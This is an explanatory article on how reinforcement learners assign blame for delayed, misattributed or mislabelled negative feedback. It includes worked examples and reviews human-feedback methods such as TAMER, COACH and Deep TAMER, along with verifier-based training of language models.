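# Delayed, misattributed and mislabelled negative feedback in reinforcement learning

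## Punishment, negative reinforcement and correction, and how a learner assigns blame

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, using numerical feedback on how well it did. Negative feedback should make the program less likely to repeat a mistake, but this works only if the program connects the feedback with that mistake. Feedback often arrives after the program has moved on to other actions, and the program may then misattribute it and change an action that did no harm. The time between an action and the arrival of the feedback meant for it is the feedback delay. Mislabelled feedback is feedback whose sign or content does not fit the action, for example because a trainer hit the wrong button or a marking program rejected a correct answer.

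These problems arise in game-playing agents trained by a person at a keyboard, in robots whose operators take over the controls, and in large language models (the programs behind chatbots) that are penalized for failed answers. Researchers in these areas share a vocabulary but use some words differently.

### Four terms for negative signals

A delivery robot might keep cutting across its owner's lawn. Whenever it drives onto the grass, the owner presses a button that gives it a score of −1. This is punishment, a negative signal that follows an action and is meant to make the action less frequent. Psychologists define punishment by its effect, so shouting at a dog counts as punishment for barking only if the dog then barks less. Engineers define it by its purpose, or simply by the minus sign, and their definition is more useful for studying penalties that fail.

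Now suppose the owner fits a buzzer that sounds as long as the wheels touch grass and costs the robot points every second. Driving off the lawn silences it, and over time the robot drives off sooner. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, the strengthening of behaviour that removes or avoids something unpleasant. "Negative" refers to the removal. The behaviour in question becomes more common, which is the opposite of what punishment does. (If the robot learns to keep the buzzer from ever starting, the psychologist's term is avoidance learning.)

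Machine-learning papers often use "negative reinforcement" to mean punishment, and the usage is old. *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) describes a trainer who sends a machine positive or negative reinforcement after each response. Let $p$ be the probability that an animal turns right at a fork, and $q$ a number between 0 and 1. After a right turn, reward changes $p$ to $qp + (1-q)$, and negative reinforcement changes it to $qp$. With $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.5$, reward raises the probability to 0.55 and negative reinforcement lowers it to 0.45. Lowering the probability this way removes nothing unpleasant, so a psychologist would not call it negative reinforcement. Minsky compared the operation to extinction, the fading of a behaviour that is no longer rewarded.

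Evaluative feedback signals how good an action was, but not what to do instead. If the owner rates yesterday's route two out of ten, the rating doesn't show the robot which route would have earned a ten. Punishment is the low end of this scale. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the person giving such feedback to a sports coach, who cannot match the athlete's performance but can still judge it usefully. People usually give this feedback with buttons, but Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, also review feedback that software reads from faces and voices, or from the brain's electrical response to seeing an error. The trainer may produce that brain response without intending to give feedback.

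A correction shows or tells the learner what it should have done. In a takeover, which is one kind of correction, a human temporarily takes control from the learner, as when the owner uses a joystick to steer the robot onto the pavement. Corrections carry more information than scores because they point to a better action, but the person giving them has to be able to do the task.

### States, rewards and advantages

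Both surveys describe the learning problem in a standard form, the Markov decision process. At each time step the learner observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state that depends only on the old state and the action. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The state is the picture on the screen, or the last few pictures; the action is a move of the character; and the reward is what the move adds to the score, which is zero for most moves. In this framework, a punishment is a negative reward. The learner chooses actions according to its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. One complete run at the task is an attempt, also called a rollout, trajectory or episode.

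The learner's aim is to make the return as large as possible, that is, the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. A penalty of −1 that arrives as the tenth reward from now contributes −0.91 to the return with $\gamma = 0.99$, −0.39 with $\gamma = 0.9$, and about −0.002 with $\gamma = 0.5$. Late penalties therefore have almost no effect on a learner with a low discount factor, even if it attributes them to the right actions.

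The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the return that the learner can expect from that state if it goes on following its policy. The action value, $Q(s,a)$, is the same expectation when the learner first takes action $a$. The difference between them is the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than the learner's average behaviour in that state. In the example of the robot on the lawn with the buzzer sounding, leaving at once might have an expected return of −0.1 and carrying on across −0.6. If the robot currently leaves 20% of the time, the value of the state is 0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.5. Leaving therefore has an advantage of +0.4 and carrying on has −0.1. Both actions have negative expected returns, but leaving will become more common because its advantage is positive. This is negative reinforcement in the psychologist's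 sense, and the same subtraction also produces punishment. Perhaps this is why engineers have felt so little need for separate words.

### Which action was to blame?

Credit assignment means deciding which earlier actions, or which features of them, a reward or penalty should change. Minsky introduced the problem with games such as chess, where the program learns whether it won or lost but "each ultimate success (or failure) is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". If a game takes a million decisions, the program could give each one a millionth of the credit. Minsky argued that this works when the decisions are sufficiently independent of one another, but that machines built on such an assumption are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

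Minsky's cautionary example was a program by the computer scientist Richard Friedberg that was meant to learn to write programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them on a simple task such as combining two bits, and recorded success or failure. Each success made the individual instructions, in their fixed places, more likely to appear again. The program learned some very easy tasks, but it took about a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. Minsky blamed the credit assignment, because the program rewarded instructions individually, while an instruction is useful only as part of a group that does a job together.

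In a case like Friedberg's, a poor rule for assigning credit can be worse than no learning. Minsky favoured breaking a task into parts, each with its own local successes, and training on problems of gradually rising difficulty. He also admired how Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned. The program scored a position directly, scored it again after looking several moves ahead, and used the difference as its learning signal, so it could learn at every move without waiting for the game to end.

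Sutton's (1984) doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, examined how a learner can assign credit and blame when feedback is delayed. One of the systems he explored was a pole balancer he had built with Andrew Barto and Charles Anderson, in which a cart moves left and right along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. The only external signal comes when the pole tips too far or the cart hits the end of the track, which may be many steps after the push that caused the failure. One component of the system held the rule for pushing the cart. The other learned from the failures to estimate how dangerous each situation was, and passed those estimates to the first at each step, turning the delayed penalty into a series of immediate ones.

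Later authors have reworded the credit assignment problem many times without changing it much. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) collects half a dozen versions and restates the problem as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. The common algorithms start from timing, but an action that came shortly before a penalty may have had no influence on it.

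### Three learners on a four-step chain

A small example shows the differences. An attempt passes through four states in order, and a penalty of −1 follows the fourth. There is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). Each learner starts with a value of 0 for every state and moves its estimates halfway towards each new target (a step size $\alpha$ of 0.5).

The simplest learner uses whole-attempt averaging (Monte Carlo learning in textbooks). When an attempt ends, it moves the value of every state it visited towards the total reward. All four values drop to −0.5 after one attempt.

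One-step temporal-difference learning does not wait. After each step it computes an error,

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and adds $\alpha\delta_t$ to the value of the state it has just left. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, contrasted the two approaches: conventional methods assign credit by the gap between a prediction and the final outcome, and temporal-difference methods by the gap between one prediction and the next. On the first pass along the chain, the first three errors are all zero, since the learner predicted nothing bad and met nothing bad. Only the last state takes any blame. On the second attempt the third state leads to a state with a bad reputation, so its value falls too. Blame moves back one state per attempt, and reaches the first state on the fourth.

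Eligibility traces speed this up. A trace is a fading memory of recent states or actions. At every step the learner multiplies all its traces by $\gamma\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, and adds 1 to the trace of the current state. Each error then changes every state's estimated value in proportion to its trace. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the traces at the moment of the penalty are 0.512, 0.64, 0.8 and 1.

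| Value of each state | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step temporal difference, after 1 attempt | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Eligibility traces, after 1 attempt | −0.26 | −0.32 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| Whole-attempt averaging, after 1 attempt | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| One-step temporal difference, after 4 attempts | −0.06 | −0.31 | −0.69 | −0.94 |

If the learner runs the same chain repeatedly, all three methods settle on −1 for every state, which is correct because the penalty is certain from the start. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives one-step learning, and setting it to 1 comes close to whole-attempt averaging. The discount factor $\gamma$ also reduces the effect of late penalties, but it changes the correct values (with $\gamma = 0.9$ the first state would settle at −0.73), whereas $\lambda$ changes only how the learner reaches them.

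The chain so far offers no choice, so the learner can't make a mistake. Pignatelli and colleagues use a toy problem in which the first action alone determines the outcome, and the chain is easy to adapt to work the same way. Suppose the first state has two doors, a left one that leads through the remaining three states to the penalty and a right one that leads out without a penalty. The learner can still choose between actions in the three later states, but none of them affects the outcome, so the only possible mistake is taking the left door.

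After a single failed attempt, every method assigns blame incorrectly. One-step learning blames only the last state. Traces put about twice as much blame on the harmless last step as on the first step, which caused the failure. Both methods favour recent steps, but recency is a poor guide to the cause here. Whole-attempt averaging spreads the blame evenly, so three quarters of it falls on harmless steps.

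More attempts correct the misplaced blame. Suppose the learner picks each door half the time and has tried both often enough for its values to be accurate. The first state is then worth −0.5, and each later state on a failed attempt is worth −1. Stepping through the left door gives a temporal-difference error of −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5. Each later step gives an error of exactly 0, including the last one, where the penalty arrives as predicted. The whole error now appears at the mistake, three steps before the punishment. The advantages are likewise −0.5 for the left door, +0.5 for the right door, and 0 for every later action.

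This is the best way reinforcement learning has to handle delay, but it depends on good value estimates. To get them, the learner must have tried the alternative often enough for luck to average out. Averaging over whole attempts carries blame back over any distance at once, but the total includes every chance event later in the attempt, and an early action gets credit or blame for all of them. One-step learning takes in only one step's worth of chance at a time, but it carries blame back slowly and relies on estimates that may be wrong. Eligibility traces are a compromise between the two.

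### Which aspect of it?

After a learner finds the moment that led to a bad outcome, it must still work out what was wrong with what happened then. Suppose a household robot knocks a cup off a table, and the learner correctly blames the sweep of the arm. It still has to determine whether the arm was too fast, whether it was too near the edge, or whether the problem was that the cup was red.

Researchers call this structural credit assignment, but they define the structure differently. Kaelbling (1996), in *Generalization over Input*, defines the problem as deciding how different aspects of the input affect the value of the output, which is the question about the red cup. Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* uses the term for the component structures, or internal decisions, behind an action. Pignatelli and colleagues use it for blame among the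 individual parameters of a neural network, which their survey does not cover. Kaelbling's sense, blame over features, matters most for a person giving feedback, because that person's objection is nearly always to some aspect of what the learner did.

The usual mechanism is easy to follow when the value is the sum of the weights of the features present. Suppose the features are "fast", "near the edge" and "red cup", all with weights of 0. The cup falls and the penalty is −1, so the error is −1. With a step size of 0.3, each weight drops by 0.3. The learner has no grounds yet for treating the features differently, because all three were present. Next the robot moves a red cup slowly across the middle of the table, and nothing happens. The prediction was −0.3 and the outcome was 0, so the weight for red rises by 0.09, to −0.21. After seven such trips the weight is about −0.02, and red gets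 almost no blame for the fall.

If "fast" and "near the edge" always occur together, this rule cannot separate them, however much experience the robot gets, and the robot may go on to avoid edges when the problem was speed. A penalty can therefore teach the wrong lesson even when it is timely and accurate. The same difficulty arises in neural networks, which learn their own features and may have billions of parameters where this example has three weights. Their training procedure can calculate how much each parameter contributed to an output, but this does not show which of two features that always occur together broke the cup.

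### From blame to changed behaviour

Values and advantages are judgements, and the learner still has to act on them. Policy-gradient methods do this by adjusting the policy directly. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, Poole and Lee give the update as

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \, A(s,a).$$

The middle term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action just taken more probable. The advantage scales the move, and its sign determines whether the parameters move in that direction or the opposite one. In the two-door example, suppose each door has one adjustable preference score, the scores start equal, and the step size is 1. The learner goes through the left door, whose advantage is −0.5. The update lowers the left door's score by 0.25 and raises the right door's by the same amount, so the probability of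 choosing left falls from 50% to about 38%.

A learner without a good estimate of the advantage can use the result of the whole attempt instead. The failed attempt then pushes down all four actions equally, the three harmless ones as well as the left door. The pushes on the harmless actions cancel out over many attempts, because the learner punishes each alternative in proportion to how often it takes it. Over only a few attempts they do not cancel, and the policy drifts for no reason. Many systems therefore train a second component to estimate values while the first learns the policy, an arrangement called actor-critic, which the pole balancer of the 1980s already used.

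Language models learn by the same update. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an attempt is a complete answer. In training on human preferences, people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices. It gives each answer a score $r$, and the probability that a person prefers answer $x$ to answer $y$ is modelled as $1/(1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))})$. The language model then trains to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. Either way, an answer is treated as bad because it lost a comparison, and people never have to mark it as wrong in absolute terms.

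Developers often train models on mathematics and programming with a verifier, a program or model that marks each answer right or wrong, for instance by checking a final number against a key or running code against tests. In one common scheme, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer's advantage is its mark minus the group's average. If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and two of eight are right, the average is 0.25. Each right answer then gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, even though no mark was below zero. A verifier can also err by marking a correct answer wrong (a false negative) or a wrong answer right (a false positive).

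An outcome reward is a single score for a whole attempt, based on its final result. Every token in a wrong answer then receives the same −0.25, so the blame is averaged over the whole attempt, which may be thousands of steps long. A process reward scores each step separately, which helps locate the error, but it requires a person or program that can judge the steps.

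## Matching late human feedback to the action it was meant for

A delivery robot drives along a pavement while its owner walks behind it with a remote control that has a "yes" button and a "no" button. The robot mistakenly swerves towards the road, then corrects the mistake by braking and then steering back to the middle of the pavement. Each of the three actions takes half a second. The owner needs a moment to see the swerve, judge it and press the button, so the "no" arrives 0.7 seconds after the swerve began, when the robot is already braking.

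Suppose the robot's program keeps a score for each action, starting from 0. It treats every press as feedback on what the robot is doing at that instant, and moves that action's score halfway towards −1 for a "no" or +1 for a "yes". After one such incident braking scores −0.5, and after three it scores −0.875. The robot has therefore learned that braking is bad, while the score for swerving is still 0. Praise can be misattributed in the same way. If the owner presses "yes" for the steady driving just before the swerve, the press may come during the swerve and raise its score.

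More practice doesn't correct this error, because braking follows swerving every time and so every incident repeats it. The learner in the two-door example corrected its misplaced blame by estimating the value of each state, but this program makes no such estimates.

A learner that estimates future returns would eventually learn to avoid the swerve. The "no" follows the swerve whatever the robot does next, so coasting or accelerating after a swerve would draw the same penalty as braking. Once the robot has tried all of them, it expects a low return from each, and temporal-difference learning lowers the estimated value of the swerve that led to them. But this takes many swerves towards the road with a person watching, and the robot must be able to tell from its current state that it has just swerved. Assigning the "no" to the swerve in the first place takes far fewer swerves.

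### Delay in animals and in theory

Late punishment also works less well on animals. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, reviewed experiments mostly on rats, cats and dogs, and reported that a punishment suppresses a response more when it follows closely. Psychologists had found this effect, which they called the gradient of temporal delay of punishment, in runways, lever boxes and two-compartment shuttle boxes. Cats that received a shock while eating retreated and were slow to eat again, and some starved themselves after a few repetitions. But when the shock came first, as a signal that food was available, a cat might start eating within five seconds. Cohen (1968), in *Punishment*, varied both the strength of the shock and its delay, which was 0, 7, 14 or 28 seconds after a response that earned rats a reward. For some rats, stronger shocks suppressed the response steadily more over a range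 of intensities, and for others the effect set in abruptly. Unlike a rat, a program can log every action with its exact time and search the log when the punishment arrives, but it still needs a rule for how far back to search.

*Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) extends the Markov decision process to three kinds of delay. The learner may observe the current state late, an action may take effect late, or the learner may collect an action's cost late (a cost is a reward with its sign reversed). Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht showed how to convert a process with constant or random delays into one without delays that differs only in the size of its state space. Their intuition was that it doesn't matter when the learner collects a cost, provided the discounting is right. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, dividing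 a penalty that arrives three steps late by 0.729 (0.9³) restores its full weight.

The larger state space comes from adding recent history to the state. If observations always arrive three steps late, the learner can define its state as the last situation it saw plus the three actions it has taken since. *Sampling to Achieve the Goal* (2024) describes this augmentation as the main result for constant delays. With four possible actions, each original state becomes 64 states, and the learner needs experience of all of them. Ignoring the delay can be worse. Nath, Baranwal and Khadilkar (2021) observe that delays often degrade reinforcement learning so badly that the algorithms learn nothing substantial, and they base their own method on a similar conversion.

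These results are of limited help with a person's button presses. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2022) allows the costs of one attempt to arrive any number of attempts later, and the delays need not follow any pattern. But it assumes that the costs arrive together with the record of the attempt they belong to. The owner's "no" comes without such a record, so the robot has to infer from the timing which action it was meant for.

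### How TAMER divides the blame

The standard way to infer which action the feedback was meant for comes from TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) observed that an attentive trainer has already done the hardest part of credit assignment. The trainer can see that a swerve will lead to trouble and object before any crash. The learner therefore only has to search the short stretch of time the trainer could have been reacting to, instead of tracing an outcome back through the whole attempt.

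A TAMER learner gets no reward from the environment. It learns a model, $\hat H(s,a)$, that predicts how the trainer will respond to each action in each state, and then takes the action with the highest prediction. If there are several seconds between actions, the trainer can comment on each one before the next begins, and the learner applies every signal to the latest action. When the learner takes several actions a second, the trainer can't comment on each one in time, so the learner spreads each signal over several recent time steps.

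To do this it needs a delay density, $f(x)$, which describes how likely it is that the trainer is responding to something that happened $x$ seconds ago. The credit for a time step that began $t_i$ seconds before the signal and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it is the area under the density between those two times:

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

Since the total area is 1, the credits add up to 1. Each credit is the probability that the trainer meant that step, assuming every signal has exactly one target. Knox and Stone conceded that this assumption would sometimes be wrong but expected little harm, because the credit spreads over neighbouring steps. They set the density to zero for the first 0.2 seconds because studies of human response times suggest that nobody reacts faster.

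Knox and Stone's second test task, Mountain Car, illustrates the arithmetic. A simulated car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to build momentum. It takes an action about every 150 milliseconds. They assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, so the probability density is 2.5 over that range and zero elsewhere. The credits for a signal that arrives just as a step ends are as follows.

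| Time step | Seconds before the signal | Part of it inside the 0.2–0.6 s window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 | none | 0 |
| Second latest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

A learner that didn't account for the delay would have assigned all of the feedback to the latest of the four steps, the only one the trainer couldn't have been reacting to.

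The program then uses the credits to combine the steps into one. Each step has a list of features, $\phi_i$, that describe the state and the action. The program multiplies each list by the step's credit and adds them up:

$$\bar\phi = \sum_i c_i\,\phi_i$$

With a linear model, the predicted feedback for this blend is $w \cdot \bar\phi$, where $w$ is the list of weights. The program compares the prediction with the signal $h$ that the trainer sent and corrects the weights:

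$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w\cdot\bar\phi)\,\bar\phi$$

Suppose the weights start at 0, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the trainer sends a −1. If each step has its own feature, the four weights change by 0, −0.125, −0.1875 and −0.1875. If the car was pushing left in roughly the same place during the three earlier steps, they share a feature, the credits for it add up to 1, and its weight falls by 0.5. Spreading the blame therefore does not weaken the correction when the learner was doing the same thing throughout the window. When there is no signal, the program leaves the weights unchanged, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

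The same window also works for the delivery robot if the "no" arrives at 0.7 seconds. The swerve then lies between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds in the past and fills the whole window, so it gets all the blame. If the "no" arrives at 0.9 seconds, half of the window falls on the swerve and half on the braking, and both scores drop to −0.25. If the owner then says "yes" to the braking with the same 0.9-second delay, half of the praise goes to the braking and half to the steering back. This leaves the swerve at −0.25, the braking at +0.03 and the steering back at +0.28, which is the right ranking after a single incident. If the owner only ever says "no", the scores for the swerve and the braking fall together until both reach −1, for the same reason that the household robot could not separate speed from nearness to the edge when the two always occurred together.

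### What the first trainers achieved

Knox and Stone had volunteers train on-screen agents by pressing one key for positive feedback and another for negative. The volunteers heard instructions that didn't explain how the agents learned. In each task, at least a quarter of them couldn't program.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, where an action is the final placement of a falling piece. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. One earlier learner in Knox and Stone's comparison had reached 5 lines by then and needed 120 games to reach 50. Other programs eventually did far better than any of these (a genetic algorithm cleared 586,103 lines per game), but only after thousands of games, and the genetic algorithm had learned nothing in its first 500. Most of the human trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game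 because they didn't think their agent could improve further. The result is strong evidence for the value of human feedback, but it doesn't show how well TAMER handles delay, because the agents placed less than one piece a second and used the version without the credit assigner.

Knox and Stone tested the credit assigner in Mountain Car with nineteen trainers. Each trainer did three runs of twenty episodes, and the first run counted as practice. They compared the results with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a reinforcement learner that uses eligibility traces and gets its reward from the environment. One version was tuned to do well after three episodes and the other after twenty. The human-trained agents consistently beat the three-episode version. They beat the twenty-episode version for about five episodes and then performed about as well. Agents with the five best trainers outperformed both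 versions, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the twenty-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

So ordinary people could train a fast-moving agent even though their feedback arrived several actions late. The delay density's contribution is less clear, because Knox and Stone did not run the same agents without the credit assigner.

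Physical robots add a delay of their own. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), Knox, Stone and Breazeal used TAMER to teach Nexi, a wheeled robot, to move in relation to an object the trainer carried. After Nexi chose a new action, its motors took time to produce a visible change. A trainer who objected to a left turn might press the button after the program had already ended the turn. The reward then went to the wrong action, even though the trainer had reacted promptly.

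Knox and colleagues dealt with this mainly by slowing down the robot's decisions. Turns lasted 2.5 seconds and other actions 1.5 seconds, long enough for the trainer to see and respond to each one. With their assumed delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, any press that comes more than 0.8 seconds into an action is credited entirely to that action. When two actions had equal predicted reward, the robot repeated the previous one, which reduced the number of ambiguous changeovers. To guard against the remaining errors, the program predicted feedback by averaging over similar past situations, which limited the effect of any one mistaken press. It also shrank the predictions towards zero so that a few harsh early signals would not make Nexi abandon an action permanently.

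The first author taught Nexi five behaviours this way, and nearly all the failed sessions failed because the trainer was wrong about what the robot was doing or sensing. The most common cause was a tracking failure rather than motor lag. The cameras sometimes lost sight of the object, and Nexi kept acting on its last known position while the trainer judged the robot by the real one. An audible alarm solved this problem. A delay density could not have, because the trainer's feedback was based on an object position that the robot did not have.

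### Fixed shifts and wide windows

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. At that rate, a person who reacts in half a second is about fifteen actions behind. The paper's algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage and uses it directly to update the policy. To account for delay, the program attaches each signal to the action from six steps earlier, a fixed shift of 0.198 seconds, and uses an eligibility trace to carry the signal further back.

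For ordinary feedback of +1 or −1, MacGlashan and colleagues set the trace to keep 95% of its strength from one step to the next, so it falls by half in about 0.45 seconds. COACH therefore gives the most weight to the action a person would be judging if they reacted as quickly as possible. About 38% of the weight goes to actions more than 0.8 seconds old, although the paper gives the usual human delay as 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The trace fits human reaction times only loosely, but it has the advantage of never cutting off completely.

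The third button on the trainer's controller sent a +4 with a much longer trace, which kept 99.99% of its strength at each step. An action taken two minutes earlier still received about 70% of the effect. This button was used for luring, a technique from animal training. The trainer first taught the TurtleBot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and finally sent the +4 to reinforce the whole sequence of turning, approaching and stopping. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER, with a window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, had no way to reward a long stretch of behaviour and failed at this task, as MacGlashan and colleagues had expected.

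COACH learned all five behaviours that MacGlashan and colleagues tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a co-author did the training and the results are qualitative. TAMER also tended to forget what it had learned earlier, which MacGlashan and colleagues traced to how it interprets feedback, a problem unrelated to delay.

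A different kind of compromise appears in Deep TAMER, which replaces the linear model with a neural network that can learn from images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, kept the delay density but moved it to another place in the calculation. TAMER blends the recent steps and asks the blend to match the signal. Deep TAMER asks every recent step to match the whole signal by itself, and uses the credit to decide how much each mismatch counts:

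$$\text{loss} = c_i\,\big[\hat H(s_i,a_i) - h\big]^2$$

Warnell and colleagues also used a much wider window, which covered actions taken between 0.2 and 4 seconds before the signal. Their agents played the Atari game *Bowling* at about 20 steps a second, so each signal applied to 76 steps. Since trainers sent a signal roughly every 25 steps, a typical action received about three signals.

In the short run, this can give a mistake a positive score. Suppose the quick owner of the delivery robot sends a "no" for the swerve, then a "yes" for the braking and another for the steering back, each 0.7 seconds after the action. All three signals arrive within four seconds of the swerve, so the best-fitting score for the swerve is the average of −1, +1 and +1, or about +0.33. The steady driving just before it also gets +0.33, because the same three signals fall within its window. The braking and the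 steering back each get +1. These scores separate the repairs from the mistake, but not yet the mistake from the harmless driving before it. The program learns that difference only from other occasions, when the robot drives steadily without swerving and the owner doesn't send a "no".

The choice of window matters most when the trainer reacts slowly. The next table shows how each rule would assign a single "no" that arrives 0.9 seconds after the swerve starts.

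| Rule | Driving before the swerve | Swerve | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for delay | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| TAMER, 0.2–0.6 s | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| TAMER, 0.2–0.8 s | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| COACH, 0.198 s shift and short trace | 34% | 39% | 27% |
| Deep TAMER, 0.2–4 s | 82% | 13% | 5% |

A narrow time window assigns negative feedback to only a few actions, but they are the wrong ones if the designer has misjudged the trainer's reaction time. A wide window nearly always includes the right action but also penalizes many others, so the agent needs repeated feedback to learn which action the trainer meant.

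In *Bowling*, the agents evidently learned despite the wide window's drawbacks. Nine people each practised for ten minutes and then trained an agent for fifteen, which produced on the order of a thousand signals. The program stored each signal with the steps in its window and learned from this store every ten steps, so it could use each signal many times. On average the agents overtook their trainers' own scores after seven minutes, and by the end six of the nine trainers had an agent that played better than they did. The wide window may also suit the game, because a ball takes time to reach the pins and some trainers probably waited to see how many fell before they judged the throw. Warnell and colleagues did not test this. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images with five trainers. Warnell and colleagues attribute this to its linear model, so their comparison doesn't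 show which window was better.

### A trainer whose delay is known

It is hard to measure how much delay harms learning with human trainers, because nobody knows which action each press was meant for. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by using a program as the trainer. In an 8×8 maze, the program gave +1 for a move that brought the agent closer to the goal and −1 for any other move. It delivered the feedback immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6, and two steps late with probability 0.1. The researchers could also make the program skip some feedback or stop giving feedback permanently after 30 episodes.

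They compared four learners. The first was a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate action values and learned only from the maze's rewards, +1 for reaching the goal and −0.01 for every step. The second added the trainer's feedback to those rewards as if it concerned the current move. The third, Deep TAMER, learned from the trainer alone. The fourth, DQN-TAMER, trained one network on the maze's rewards and another on the trainer's feedback, and chose actions by a weighted sum of their outputs. The weight on the trainer's network started equal to the other and shrank by 0.01% at each step, so that the trainer's feedback guided early exploration and gradually lost influence.

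Adding feedback to the reward made the DQN learn faster when the feedback came without delay, but with an average delay of less than one step, it did only about as well as a DQN that had no trainer. This is the clearest evidence here that delay by itself can cancel the benefit of feedback, because the two conditions differed only in delay and Arakawa and colleagues averaged the results over 30 runs.

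DQN-TAMER was the most robust to late and infrequent feedback. All the learners did worse when feedback was rare, and Deep TAMER's performance fell the most. When the trainer left after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving because it learned only from the trainer's feedback, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the maze's rewards.

Arakawa and colleagues also deliberately gave DQN-TAMER a wrong delay model, because real designers don't know the right one. The model assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely. They concluded that an approximate model is good enough, but this may be too strong. A learner that assumes no delay assigns feedback to the right move 30% of the time. One that divides each signal equally among the three possible moves always assigns 33% of it to the right move, which is hardly better. Always assigning feedback to the move one step back would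 have been right 60% of the time. DQN-TAMER's robustness therefore probably came less from its delay model than from its second source of reward and from keeping the two kinds of signal separate.

### Reading the reaction instead of the button

Part of the delay in button feedback arises because a person has to notice the action, decide that it deserves negative feedback, and press the button. A facial expression doesn't require the last two steps, so Arakawa and colleagues also tried using expressions as feedback. A camera filmed a person watching a small car robot explore a real maze, and a neural network classified the person's expression. A happy face counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness counted as −1. The classifier got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but the robot still learned to get through the maze. The demonstration had no comparison group, so it doesn't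 show whether the timing of facial feedback was more useful than that of button presses would have been.

The brain's response to seeing an error, which Poole and Lee also review, comes sooner still, and scalp electrodes can detect it within a fraction of a second. Its timing should also vary less than that of a thumb response, because it requires no decision or movement, and a more regular delay allows a narrower window. Knox and colleagues thought TAMER's feedback would suit brain- or muscle-signal interfaces for disabled users, because these signals carry too little information for detailed control but could convey "good" and "bad".

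Neither kind of signal shows which action prompted it. When a robot makes thirty decisions a second, a person's wince could still be a reaction to any of several decisions, and a system that reads scalp recordings has to pick a faint signal out of much stronger background activity. An involuntary reaction may also have nothing to do with the robot, as when the owner of the delivery robot winces at a passing lorry.

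### Feedback that comes before the action

All of these methods assume that the action came first and the feedback second, but some trainers don't work that way. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie moved between a shelf, a table and an oven, and could pick up, put down and use flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. Participants could use the mouse to send her a positive or negative score at any time. If they clicked on an object first, the score was supposed to be about that object.

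Many people used these messages to tell Sophie what to do next, although the instructions described them as feedback. Eight of the 18 gave fewer than half of their object scores to the object she had used last. Fifteen rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of her. Leaving an empty bowl on the shelf is not part of any successful cake recipe, so Thomaz and colleagues concluded that these people were encouraging her to pick it up. In interviews, some participants said they had used the scores to point to the right object. Others said they never understood what the object scores meant, so some of the fifteen may have been clicking experimentally.

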